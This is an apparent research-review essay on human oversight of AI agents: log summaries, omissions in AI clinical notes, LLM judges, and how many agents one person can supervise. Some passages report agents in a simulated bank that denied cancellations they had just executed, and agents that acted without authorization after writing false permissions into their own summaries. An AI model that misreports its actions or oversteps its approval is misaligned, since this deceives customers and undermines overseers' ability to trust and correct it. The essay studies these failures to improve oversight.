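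The rise in misplaced confidence is the clearest effect, at 0.85, but its interval (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero. The interval is also calculated as if the 22 judgements were independent, although they came from at most 12 people.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The researchers wrote the list from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the list showed a tick. The list and the log seemed to confirm each other, although both contained the same claim by the agent. An independent check of each requirement might have worked better.

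### Summaries that lead back to the evidence

A diagram of the process worked better in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). Twenty people reviewed finished agent runs, using either an ordinary chat window or the chat plus a diagram where they could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. They correctly judged 7 of 23 runs with the chat alone and 15 of 23 with the diagram.

The graph helped most with errors that changed its shape. In one run, two groups of articles had gone to the wrong destinations, and the share of people who noticed rose from one in six to five in six. The graph helped least when the agent had accepted a fictional place as a European location (two in six compared with three in six), because nothing in the graph looked unusual.

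Accuracy also varied with how people used the evidence. Those who looked only at the output judged 1 run in 10 correctly. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, judged 17 of 23 correctly, though they may already have been more careful people. Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted every run would have scored perfectly. The study didn't report how long the reviews took, so it can't show whether people caught more errors per hour.

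*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in speed, but on a different kind of task. Fifteen people directed agents that built prediction models from data, for example to forecast delivery times. Five people saw raw logs, five saw layered summaries with warnings about suspicious steps, and five used MUSE, which also let them question, check and revise a step from within the summary.

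| | Raw logs | Layered summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Correct tasks per hour | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

People using either kind of summary did more than twice as much correct work per hour as people using raw logs. But all five failures with raw logs came from three people, so the groups may have differed in ability. The summaries also came with warnings that the raw logs lacked, so Chen and colleagues can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the warnings. The difference in time between MUSE and the simpler summaries could easily be due to chance.

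### Returning to unfinished work

Someone who leaves an agent running overnight needs to know in the morning whether it has finished and what needs attention. AgentGUI, which shows agents as workers in a cartoon office, includes an automated manager for this. The manager divides the task into criteria, looks for evidence of each in the log and files, and writes an audit report. If the work is incomplete, it sends the agent back to continue.

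Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a task that required 15 files, with four small models and 50 runs of each. One audit raised completion from 44 to 78 percent for the model that benefited most, and from 92 to 98 percent for the strongest. The user would return to an obviously unfinished job less often. But the test checked only whether the files existed, so she would still have to check their contents.

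Customer-support staff face a similar problem when they take over a case from a colleague. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of AI-written notes at Airbnb. The system adds a short note whenever a conversation produces important new information, and staff can correct the notes. The researchers compared how sites that adopted the system and sites that still received one summary at the end of each conversation changed from three months before the launch to one month after.

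Handling time fell by 3 percent overall and by up to 9 percent for cases that passed through three or more staff. The saving was probably larger for those cases because each new person has to catch up on what happened before.

The share of time that staff spent writing notes fell much further, from 10 to 3 percent. In a case that used to take 100 minutes, they would save about 7 minutes of writing but finish only 3 minutes sooner. They may have spent the other 4 minutes reading and correcting the AI's notes, although the two figures come from separate analyses and may not be comparable. Customer satisfaction didn't measurably change, and the study didn't count mistakes that staff overlooked.

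### Errors caught per hour

A shorter review may be a less careful one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the available tests. People missed 43 of 71 such faults, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went on repairs, but a team whose average review time fell towards 5.8 minutes would have reason to worry.

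*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. A reviewer who overrates the AI that drafted the work checks less and lets more errors through. The paper recommends auditing a sample before skipping review. Showing that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q audited cases with no errors, or about 300 cases for a limit of 1 percent.

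The times and error counts from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' controlled study work out to 4.2 errors caught per hour with the ordinary display and 4.4 with the linked requirements. The 5 percent gain comes entirely from the shorter time and could easily be due to chance. Half the answers in the study were wrong. If one in a hundred were wrong and people caught the same share of errors, they would need about 12 hours to catch each one with the ordinary display and 11 with the linked requirements. The low-prevalence effect would probably make both times longer.

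People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so neither would meet a strict limit on misses. The evidence that AI-written summaries help people catch more errors per hour is therefore very weak, even where the summaries clearly save reading time. A larger trial could settle the question, but it would need about 140 wrong answers per display, six times as many as in the controlled study, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 54 to 70 percent.

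*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment with the right measures: primarily how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, and also how long each review takes. Reviewers would see an agent's code changes alone, with the full trajectory, or with evidence that software had extracted from the trajectory.

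## What do aggregates and summaries hide from reviewers?

A summary can be clearer and better organized than the log it came from, but it can't contain more information about what went wrong. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let F be the fault, R the full record and S a summary that someone made from R alone. The mutual information I(F; R) is the number of bits by which reading the record reduces uncertainty about the fault. The inequality is

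I(F; S) ≤ I(F; R).

The record is the summarizer's only source of information about this particular fault, so the summary can't contain any information about the fault that the record lacks. This applies to language models as well as to averages and charts. A model's general knowledge of how faults usually look can help it interpret a log, but that knowledge isn't evidence about this run. If the model also inspects the files that the agent changed, those files count as part of R.

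The inequality describes an ideal reader with unlimited time. A real reviewer may learn more from a good summary than from a log she has no time to finish. But no display can raise d′ above what a perfect reader of the full record would achieve, and someone who reads only the summary can't recover facts it leaves out.

How much a summary loses depends on the question. The loss is the difference between the two sides of the inequality, and it is zero if the summary keeps everything in the record that is relevant to F. A monthly total of a building's electricity use is all someone needs from the record to check the bill, but it can't show that a heater ran all night on the 14th.

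### Averages and downsampling

Suppose a server answers 60 requests in a minute, 59 of them in 20 milliseconds and one in 2,000. The average is

(59 × 20 + 2,000) / 60 = 53 milliseconds,

and an alarm set at 100 milliseconds stays silent. For an engineer who wants to know how busy the server was, the average is enough, because multiplying it by 60 gives the exact total. It is useless for finding out whether any customer waited more than a second, since 60 requests of 53 milliseconds each would give the same figure.

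The slow request could take 4.8 seconds before the average reached the limit. If the average covered 1,000 requests instead of 60, the slow request could take 80 seconds. The 95th percentile, a common alternative to the average, would also hide it, because fewer than 2 percent of the requests were slow and the percentile would be 20 milliseconds. Showing the maximum beside the average would reveal the problem while adding only one number to the display.

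Line charts have the same problem. A sensor that takes a reading every second produces 86,400 a day, so a one-day chart 1,000 pixels wide fits about 86 readings into each column of pixels. If the software plots the average of each column, a single reading of 2,000 among 85 readings of 20 appears as a bump to 43.

M4, published in 2014 by Uwe Jugel and colleagues, instead keeps four readings from each column: the first, the last, the lowest and the highest. The lowest and highest determine how far the line extends up and down within the column, and the first and last determine how it joins the columns on either side. This reduces the 86,400 readings to at most 4,000, and for a plain line in one colour, every pixel is the same as in a picture drawn from the full data.

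M4 therefore preserves everything this chart could have shown, but it doesn't preserve how often the extremes occurred. A column in which 40 of the 86 readings were 2,000 could look the same as a column in which only one was. Their averages would be 941 and 43. A designer has to know whether reviewers are looking for a single bad moment or a sustained problem before choosing between M4 and averaging.

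### Flaws that overview charts hide

People often check their data for flaws by looking at a chart of all of it. In 2018 Michael Correll and colleagues tested how well this works with histograms, smoothed density curves and dot plots, three common kinds of chart. People recruited online tried to pick out the chart whose data contained a planted flaw, such as a missing range of values or many repeated values. Each kind of chart could look like a reasonable summary while hiding a large flaw, depending on settings such as the width of the bars, the amount of smoothing and the opacity of the dots.

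Wide histogram bars can hide missing data. Suppose a logging error deletes every response time between 200 and 250 milliseconds. If the bars are 100 milliseconds wide, the bar from 200 to 300 is shorter than it should be, which looks like an ordinary decline. With 10-millisecond bars, the missing data leaves a visible gap five bars wide. Dot plots can hide data too, because 50 opaque dots at the same spot look like one.

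Software usually chooses a chart's bar width and smoothing, so a reviewer may not know that a curve looks smooth because of those settings and not the data. She can check by redrawing the chart with narrower bars, which takes a few seconds. But when there are few readings, narrow bars produce random bumps and gaps, so she will sometimes investigate a flaw that isn't there.

### Losses through several layers

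A long log may go through several rounds of summarizing, as it does in Anthropic's system of summaries and usage reports. If each of three layers keeps 90 percent of the relevant facts it receives, and the losses are independent, the final report contains

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 percent of them.

The effect on reviewers depends on how many facts they need to recognize a fault. When they need three facts together, all three will reach the report about 39 percent of the time (0.729³). When either of two separate traces is enough, at least one will reach the report about 93 percent of the time.

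It is a strong assumption that each layer drops facts independently, especially if the same language model writes every layer. If the model treats a certain kind of fact as minor, it will probably drop most of those facts in the first layer, so later layers will have fewer to lose. The final report might then keep close to 90 percent of the facts. But the missing 10 percent would be mostly the same kind of fact in every report, so a reviewer could read hundreds of reports without seeing one.

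### Omission, distortion and invention

A written summary can also be wrong about what it includes. Researchers have studied this most closely in medicine, where "ambient scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes for errors. These are examples of the three main kinds of error.

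| Error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor said that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The doctor's advice, with no diagnosis |
| Distortion | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| Invention | The recording of the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | A definite allergy to aspirin |

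The patient with the invented allergy had chest pain, so a doctor who trusted the note might have withheld a drug the patient urgently needed. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of phone calls.

Omissions from a note are harder to catch than distortions or inventions, because the reader has no sentence to check against the transcript. They also seem to be common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 inventions. In another evaluation it cites, the two were closer, with omissions in 47 percent of emergency department summaries and inventions in 42 percent.

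Fox and colleagues counted errors in the scribes' notes by having an AI model flag possible ones, then having two models try to refute the 5,898 that seemed important. The 618 that survived appeared in 31.3 percent of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient's existing record might have prevented, 24.8 percent of the notes contained surviving errors. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 others that they checked.

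But the share of faulty notes depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, the two-model panel found an error in 28 percent. When one of those models judged the same possible errors only by whether a reasonable reader would want them corrected, the share rose to 97 percent. Omissions made up 23 percent of the census's verified errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits by people, and different standards could also explain much of that gap. Any claim that a summary is "complete enough", including the one Anthropic's staff made about their log summaries, should come with the standard used to judge it.

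### AI judges and missing facts

A company that produces thousands of summaries can't have people check them all, so it may use another language model as a judge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such judges notice omissions. The main test has 495 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered.

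A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, although they had the transcript to compare with the note.

In practice, a judge sees one note at a time, with no perfect copy to compare it to. The table shows how often each of four methods flagged notes with an omission, how often it flagged complete notes, and the d′ calculated from those two rates.

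| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is accurate | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.0 |
| Ask whether it is accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List and check the facts in one longer answer | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

Telling the judge model to look for missing information mostly made it more likely to flag any note, complete or not. Listing the facts first worked much better. A question like "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" gives the model a specific fact to check, while "Is anything missing?" does not. The two listing methods have about the same d′, so they catch different numbers of omissions mostly because their criteria differ.

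In the third method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the software flags the note if a critical one is missing.

Giving a judge the list isn't enough by itself. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list to its instructions raised the score to 0.63, and giving it extra time to reason instead raised it to 0.67. A simpler version of the method, which required a separate verdict on every fact, scored 0.79.

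Averaging separate verdicts can also lose the benefit of making them separately. Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts into a score for how much of the transcript each note covered. Complete notes averaged 95.3 percent and notes with an omission averaged 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. At the same false-alarm rate, the averaged score detected 7.6 percent of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6 percent from the same verdicts.

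Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both listing methods did especially badly when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note: one flagged none of the 57 such cases and the other flagged four. These omissions lose less information, but the remaining mention is usually under another heading, where a hurried doctor may not look. On notes from the real scribes, the methods flagged 22 and 44 percent of the notes in which the census had found no errors. Some of those flags may have been right, since the census used a strict standard and no real note is complete.

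Fox and his co-authors sell evaluation tools and designed the method with separate checks themselves. The benchmark may favour that method, because they built the benchmark using a similar procedure. However, a cruder method with different instructions scored about as well on the same pairs, and the team released its test notes, instructions and results.

### A cheaper way to find omissions

Checking facts one at a time costs about 45 cents per note, versus about 5 cents for the single longer answer. Checking a hospital stay would cost more because it produces far more text than one consultation. Lin and colleagues reduced the cost by training a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks only whether the summary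 covers them. This took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates from this system and ten from a system that used a language model to judge the importance of every sentence. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten from the trained model and 3.3 of the ten from the other. A reviewer would therefore reject four or five of every ten candidates from the better system. The study didn't measure how many omissions both systems missed.

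The trained model also picks up doctors' habits. If doctors have regularly left out something important, the model will learn to rank that information low. Companies that monitor AI agents have a more basic problem, because they don't have decades of human-written summaries to train a model on.

### How many errors physicians catch

Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, so they do not seem to share the AI judges' particular weakness.

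These physicians did not have the source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who did have it found about half of the omissions. The tasks were different, so having the source may not explain all of the improvement. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, concludes from other simulations that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, so it is still unclear whether they are harder to spot than other errors.

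The review also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But checking takes time; in one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written draft.

Some omissions don't need correcting. An audit of 50 AI drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invented detail. When six physicians wrote notes on the same six cases by hand, they left out the same items 58 percent of the time, which suggests that many of those items were unimportant. The invented detail was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

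### Rules that an agent invents for itself

An agent working on a long task eventually has more history than its model can read at once. The agent then writes a summary, the software discards most of the earlier text, and the agent continues from the summary. An error in the summary can change what the agent does next, often before anyone has read the summary.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often agents built on two small open models wrote false rules into summaries. On one set of new tasks, 1.2 percent of summaries from one model and 2.4 percent from the other contained a restriction that didn't exist. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Two AI readers checked only the summaries that software had selected, so the true rates may be higher.

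False permissions are more dangerous. In one task, a man approved a change and then withdrew his approval, but the agent wrote in its summary that he had approved it with a condition. Chu restarted agents from the same point, either with sentences like this or with neutral text in their place. The agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false permissions and in 7 of 120 with the neutral text. The drop was smaller in a later set of runs, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

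Changing one sentence in the agents' instructions fixed part of the problem. Chu's original instructions said, "Some actions need approval." Replacing that sentence with one that explained where approval requirements come from reduced the share of summaries containing false restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new tasks.

### What an agent says and what it does

A reviewer who reads an agent's conversation with a customer is also reading a kind of summary, because the agent chooses how to describe its own actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) compared agents' descriptions with their actions. Four language models handled 3,120 customer-service episodes at a simulated bank, under five arrangements of tools and checks. Scoring software checked both the messages and the record of executed actions, and found that the agent had broken a rule in 287 episodes.

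In 26 percent of those episodes, the agent denied the action it had just taken. Typically, a customer asked to cancel a loan after the 14-day limit. The agent processed the cancellation, then told the customer that the period had expired and it couldn't cancel the loan. Anyone reading only the conversation would have concluded that the agent had correctly refused.

This can happen when the agent has to write its list of actions before its message in a single reply. In several episodes, it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but the cancellation was already in the list. Denials were most common in this arrangement, at 41 percent of violations.

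The 26 percent figure is approximate. Two AI judges identified the denials, although Huyut's blind check of 100 episodes largely agreed with them. The customer's scripted second message was also written, in these cases, as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. A simple software check found the opposite error, an explicit claim of an action the agent hadn't taken, in only 0.1 percent of episodes.

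If the figure is right, a reviewer who reads only conversations can recognize at most 74 percent of these violations. Banks and call centres often check quality by sampling conversations, and a larger sample would not remove this limit. The reviewer needs the list of executed actions, which is usually much shorter than the conversation.

Software can also compare the agent's messages with its recorded actions automatically. An ecological display reveals a leak in a tank by showing that the flows and the level don't agree. Similarly, the software can detect a contradiction when the agent processed a cancellation but sent a message refusing it. This works only if the bank's system records the actions independently of the agent's account. Even a complete action log leaves out events that happened outside the system, such as a warning that a customer gave by telephone.

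### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to link each statement in a summary to its source, so that a reviewer can check for distorted or made-up claims without searching the whole log. Checking 20 statements at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes, which may be longer than it took to read the summary. If a statement describes what an agent did, its link should lead to the record of the actions it executed rather than to the agent's description of them.

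Links from a summary to its source don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing fact has no link. Software can instead mark every passage in the source that the summary doesn't cover. Most of a long log will be marked, so the software also has to rank the marked passages by importance, as Lin and colleagues' system does, and the ranking can be wrong.

Another remedy is for reviewers to read a random sample of the original logs in full. The sample has to include logs whose summaries looked harmless. As with highlights, reviewers should read the original before the summary.

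As with closed security alerts, sampling logs catches few individual faults, so it is better for measuring how often the summaries miss faults. Showing that this rate is below 1 percent would require reading about 300 logs and finding no faults, which would take 30 hours at ten logs an hour.

That calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault in an original log. If they catch only 30 percent, roughly the rate of Biro's physicians, finding no faults in 300 logs rules out only fault rates above about 3.3 percent. Planting faults in the logs can show what share reviewers actually catch, but it takes extra work.

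A summary can also list what the software looked for and did not find. For a coding agent, it might contain "tests after the last edit: none found" and "user's approval for deleting files: none found". A reviewer is more likely to notice these lines than to notice that a summary doesn't mention tests or approval. Displays that suppress alarms can similarly show how many they have hidden and why.

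The list has to stay short. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes missing even one supporting or critical fact, they caught 59 percent of the omissions but also flagged 36 percent of the complete notes. Someone also has to choose the items in advance, so the list won't cover kinds of fault that nobody anticipated. "None found" can mean either that the tests never ran or that the software failed to recognize them, so each line should name the records the software searched.

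## Does a better display let one person supervise more systems?

Employers often buy better displays hoping that each person can supervise more machines. Robotics researchers measure this capacity as fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

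fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, one person can supervise 25/5 = 5 such agents. She helps each in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

Olsen and Goodrich divide the interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, getting oriented, planning what to do and giving the instructions. Suppose these take half a minute, three minutes, one minute and half a minute. A display that halves the time spent getting oriented cuts the interaction to 3.5 minutes and raises fan-out by a third, from 5 to about 6.7 (23.5/3.5). The gain is limited because the other three parts take as long as before. To double fan-out, the display would have to cut the time spent getting oriented to about 13 seconds.

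Longer neglect times also raise fan-out. With the old display, an agent that could work alone for 40 minutes would raise it to 9. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, without increasing the work it does. Neglect time is easy to overestimate. If an agent tends to go wrong after 10 minutes but doesn't stop until 20, its true neglect time is 10 minutes and the fan-out is only 3.

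Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more to choose between and more to remember. Software can choose for her, but if it ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel may stay at the top of the list permanently. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the fan-out formula also leaves out false alarms. If each robot raised one false alarm per cycle and each alarm took a minute to dismiss, fan-out would fall from 5 to 4.3.

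### When several systems need help at once

The formula assumes that the agents need help one at a time. If all five start together, they all stop after 20 minutes, and the last one waits another 20 minutes while the person helps the other four. With perfectly regular agents, this would happen only once, because the first queue would space them out. Real agents are irregular, so queues keep forming.

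The table shows what a standard queueing model predicts if neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the averages in the example.

| Display | Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes | 2.8 |
| Old | 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 3.2 |
| New | 5 | 66% | 3.0 minutes | 3.8 |
| New | 6 | 76% | 4.3 minutes | 4.3 |
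| New | 7 | 83% | 5.9 minutes | 4.8 |

With the old display, a person supervising five agents has nothing to do a fifth of the time, yet each agent waits about six minutes whenever it needs help. The new display halves that wait if the person still supervises five agents, but with seven agents the wait is nearly as long as before.

An agent also waits when the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

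fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If an agent waits two minutes in the queue and three minutes unnoticed, fan-out falls from 5 to 3. Halving the time spent getting oriented would raise it only to 3.4, while an alert that removed the three unnoticed minutes would raise it to 3.9. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the waits depend on how many systems the person is supervising.

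Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulator, where twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four armed drones in two half-hour sessions. The average wait was 82 seconds while the operator dealt with a drone, 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display.

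One display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became absorbed in smoothing out the schedule and neglected the drones, which waited in the queue as long as they did with a plain table of text. Capacity dropped least with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each display, so the ranking is uncertain. But unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both sessions, which suggests that designers should first make sure operators notice problems.

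### Missiles, airports and patients

Cummings and Mitchell report that operators in earlier simulators controlled from 1 to 12 drones, depending on the work. In a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were clearly worse with 16. The results also supported a rule of thumb that performance suffers when operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. A manager who applied this limit to the table above would allow four agents with the old display and five with the new one, a smaller gain than the basic formula predicts.

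Remote air traffic towers, which replace the view from the window with cameras and screens, let a controller work far from the airport. Sweden began controlling Örnsköldsvik airport this way in 2015, with one controller for one airport. Irish trials then had a controller in Dublin handle Cork and Shannon together. Wen-Chin Li, Peter Kearney and colleagues (2018) recorded controllers' eye movements in 32 such scenarios and concluded that one person could serve two airports. But eye movements don't show how many hazards a controller would miss. Controllers also have an advantage over drone operators, because they can hold a departure on the ground while they deal with the other airport.

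Hospitals have also consolidated monitoring, by having technicians in a central room watch the heart traces of patients on many wards. Noa Segall and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 42 technicians to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a simulation. Technicians with more patients took longer to respond when one patient's heart went into a lethal rhythm. This is stronger evidence than the tower study because it measured responses to a dangerous event at different workloads.

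Some of the benefit of a shared control room comes from sharing the work rather than from the displays. In the queueing model, agents wait an average of 6.2 minutes when two people each run five of them. If the two people share all ten, the average wait falls to 4.3 minutes, because one can help while the other is busy. But each person may then have to help unfamiliar agents. If that adds one minute to each interaction, the average wait rises to 6.8 minutes, which is longer than when each ran five.

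### Rules on flying several drones

The current US rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, let a pilot fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that companies would have to employ flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. One coordinator could monitor several drones at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*.

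The proposal doesn't set a general ratio of drones to people. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. This fits the evidence, because a safe number depends on how long each drone can go without help and how often several will need help at once. The final rule is due by 7 December 2026, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 3 December. The European Union and Britain also generally require an operator to get specific authorization before one person flies several drones.

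### How many AI agents people run

No comparable rule limits the number of AI agents per person. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at their own research organization about running several coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. Participants' personal maximums ranged from three to eight, though one described handing small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, mentions a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open. These are enthusiasts, so ordinary users probably run fewer.

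Nobody can supervise even one coding agent by reading everything it writes as it works. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. Keeping up with one agent would take six to nine people reading without a break.

Long and colleagues then tested ParallelPilot, which helps users divide the work, keeps a log of each session and shows all the agents on a dashboard. A card on the dashboard blinks when an agent needs an answer. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents, had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, or tickets, with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for another six without it.

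| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per hour | 16 | 27 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

With ParallelPilot, output per hour rose by 63 percent and tracking took less effort. The small rise in the feeling of control could easily be due to chance. The developers used the planner, logs and dashboard together, so the trial can't show how much the dashboard contributed. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, so the measured gain may be too small.

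Neither arrangement required the developers to review the code, and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched an actual change. The 63 percent is therefore a gain in output, not in effective monitoring throughput, which counts only work that people handle correctly. If each ticket also took five minutes to review, the time per ticket would be 8.7 minutes in the slower arrangement and 7.2 in the faster one, a gain of only 20 percent.

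Agents can also interfere with each other's work. Fan-out models often assume that the robots have independent tasks, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) do, but coding agents may edit the same file. Eleven of the 14 experienced users divided the work to prevent this. One found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

Neither ParallelPilot study measured how error detection changes as a person takes on more agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites studies in which oversight got worse when one operator monitored several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the extreme case "oversight saturation", in which people approve requests by reflex, and warns that it can begin unnoticed long before anything fails.

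Surveys suggest that people already ration their attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 percent still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely.

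People may not realize when they have taken on too much. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of faults they caught varied widely.

The agent itself can matter as much as the display. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems with nearly the same accuracy, in which people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same reliability. A reviewer could therefore cover about a third more work from the second system, the same gain as the better display gave in the fan-out example.

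### The law of stretched systems

A company that buys the better display can leave each person with five agents and shorter waits, or give each person seven. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with complex technology, expect companies to add the agents. They cite the law of stretched systems, which they credit to Larry Hirschhorn. Under this law, organizations run close to capacity and use any improvement to do more or work faster, so the safety margin doesn't grow.

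In their study of the 1991 Gulf War, Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner found that when equipment was designed to ease operators' work, commanders used it to demand more from them. More accurate altimeters let civil aviation regulators cut the vertical distance between high-flying aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet and so fit more of them into the same airspace. Long and colleagues found the same tendency on a small scale. Their experienced users started extra agents while waiting for the first, and one said that answering them all had become "full-time coding again".

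Aviation also provides the best argument against the law. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, while traffic grew enormously. Airlines and regulators evidently did not use up every safety improvement on extra flights. The law is also hard to test because it doesn't predict how much of a gain an organization will use up or how soon.

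Using the spare capacity to supervise more agents may still be worthwhile. Seven agents with the new display get about 50 percent more work done than five with the old one, and each waits no longer for help than before. But if people miss the same share of faults per agent, the total number of missed faults rises by 40 percent. The person also comes to depend on the display. If it fails and getting oriented takes three minutes again, seven agents will wait about 12 minutes on average, twice as long as five did with the old display.

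An organization can protect the margin by setting a limit before the new display arrives. It could cap the number of agents per person, as Part 107 does for drones, or the share of time that people are busy. Managers will be under pressure to relax the limit because the work it prevents is easy to see, while its benefit is mostly accidents that don't happen.

### Why gains from separate studies don't multiply

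ParallelPilot increased output per hour by a factor of 1.63. In the AgentGUI study by Zhao and colleagues, people looked up facts about agent runs 1.61 times as fast. These results do not establish that a person with both tools could do 2.6 times as much, which is the product of the two factors.

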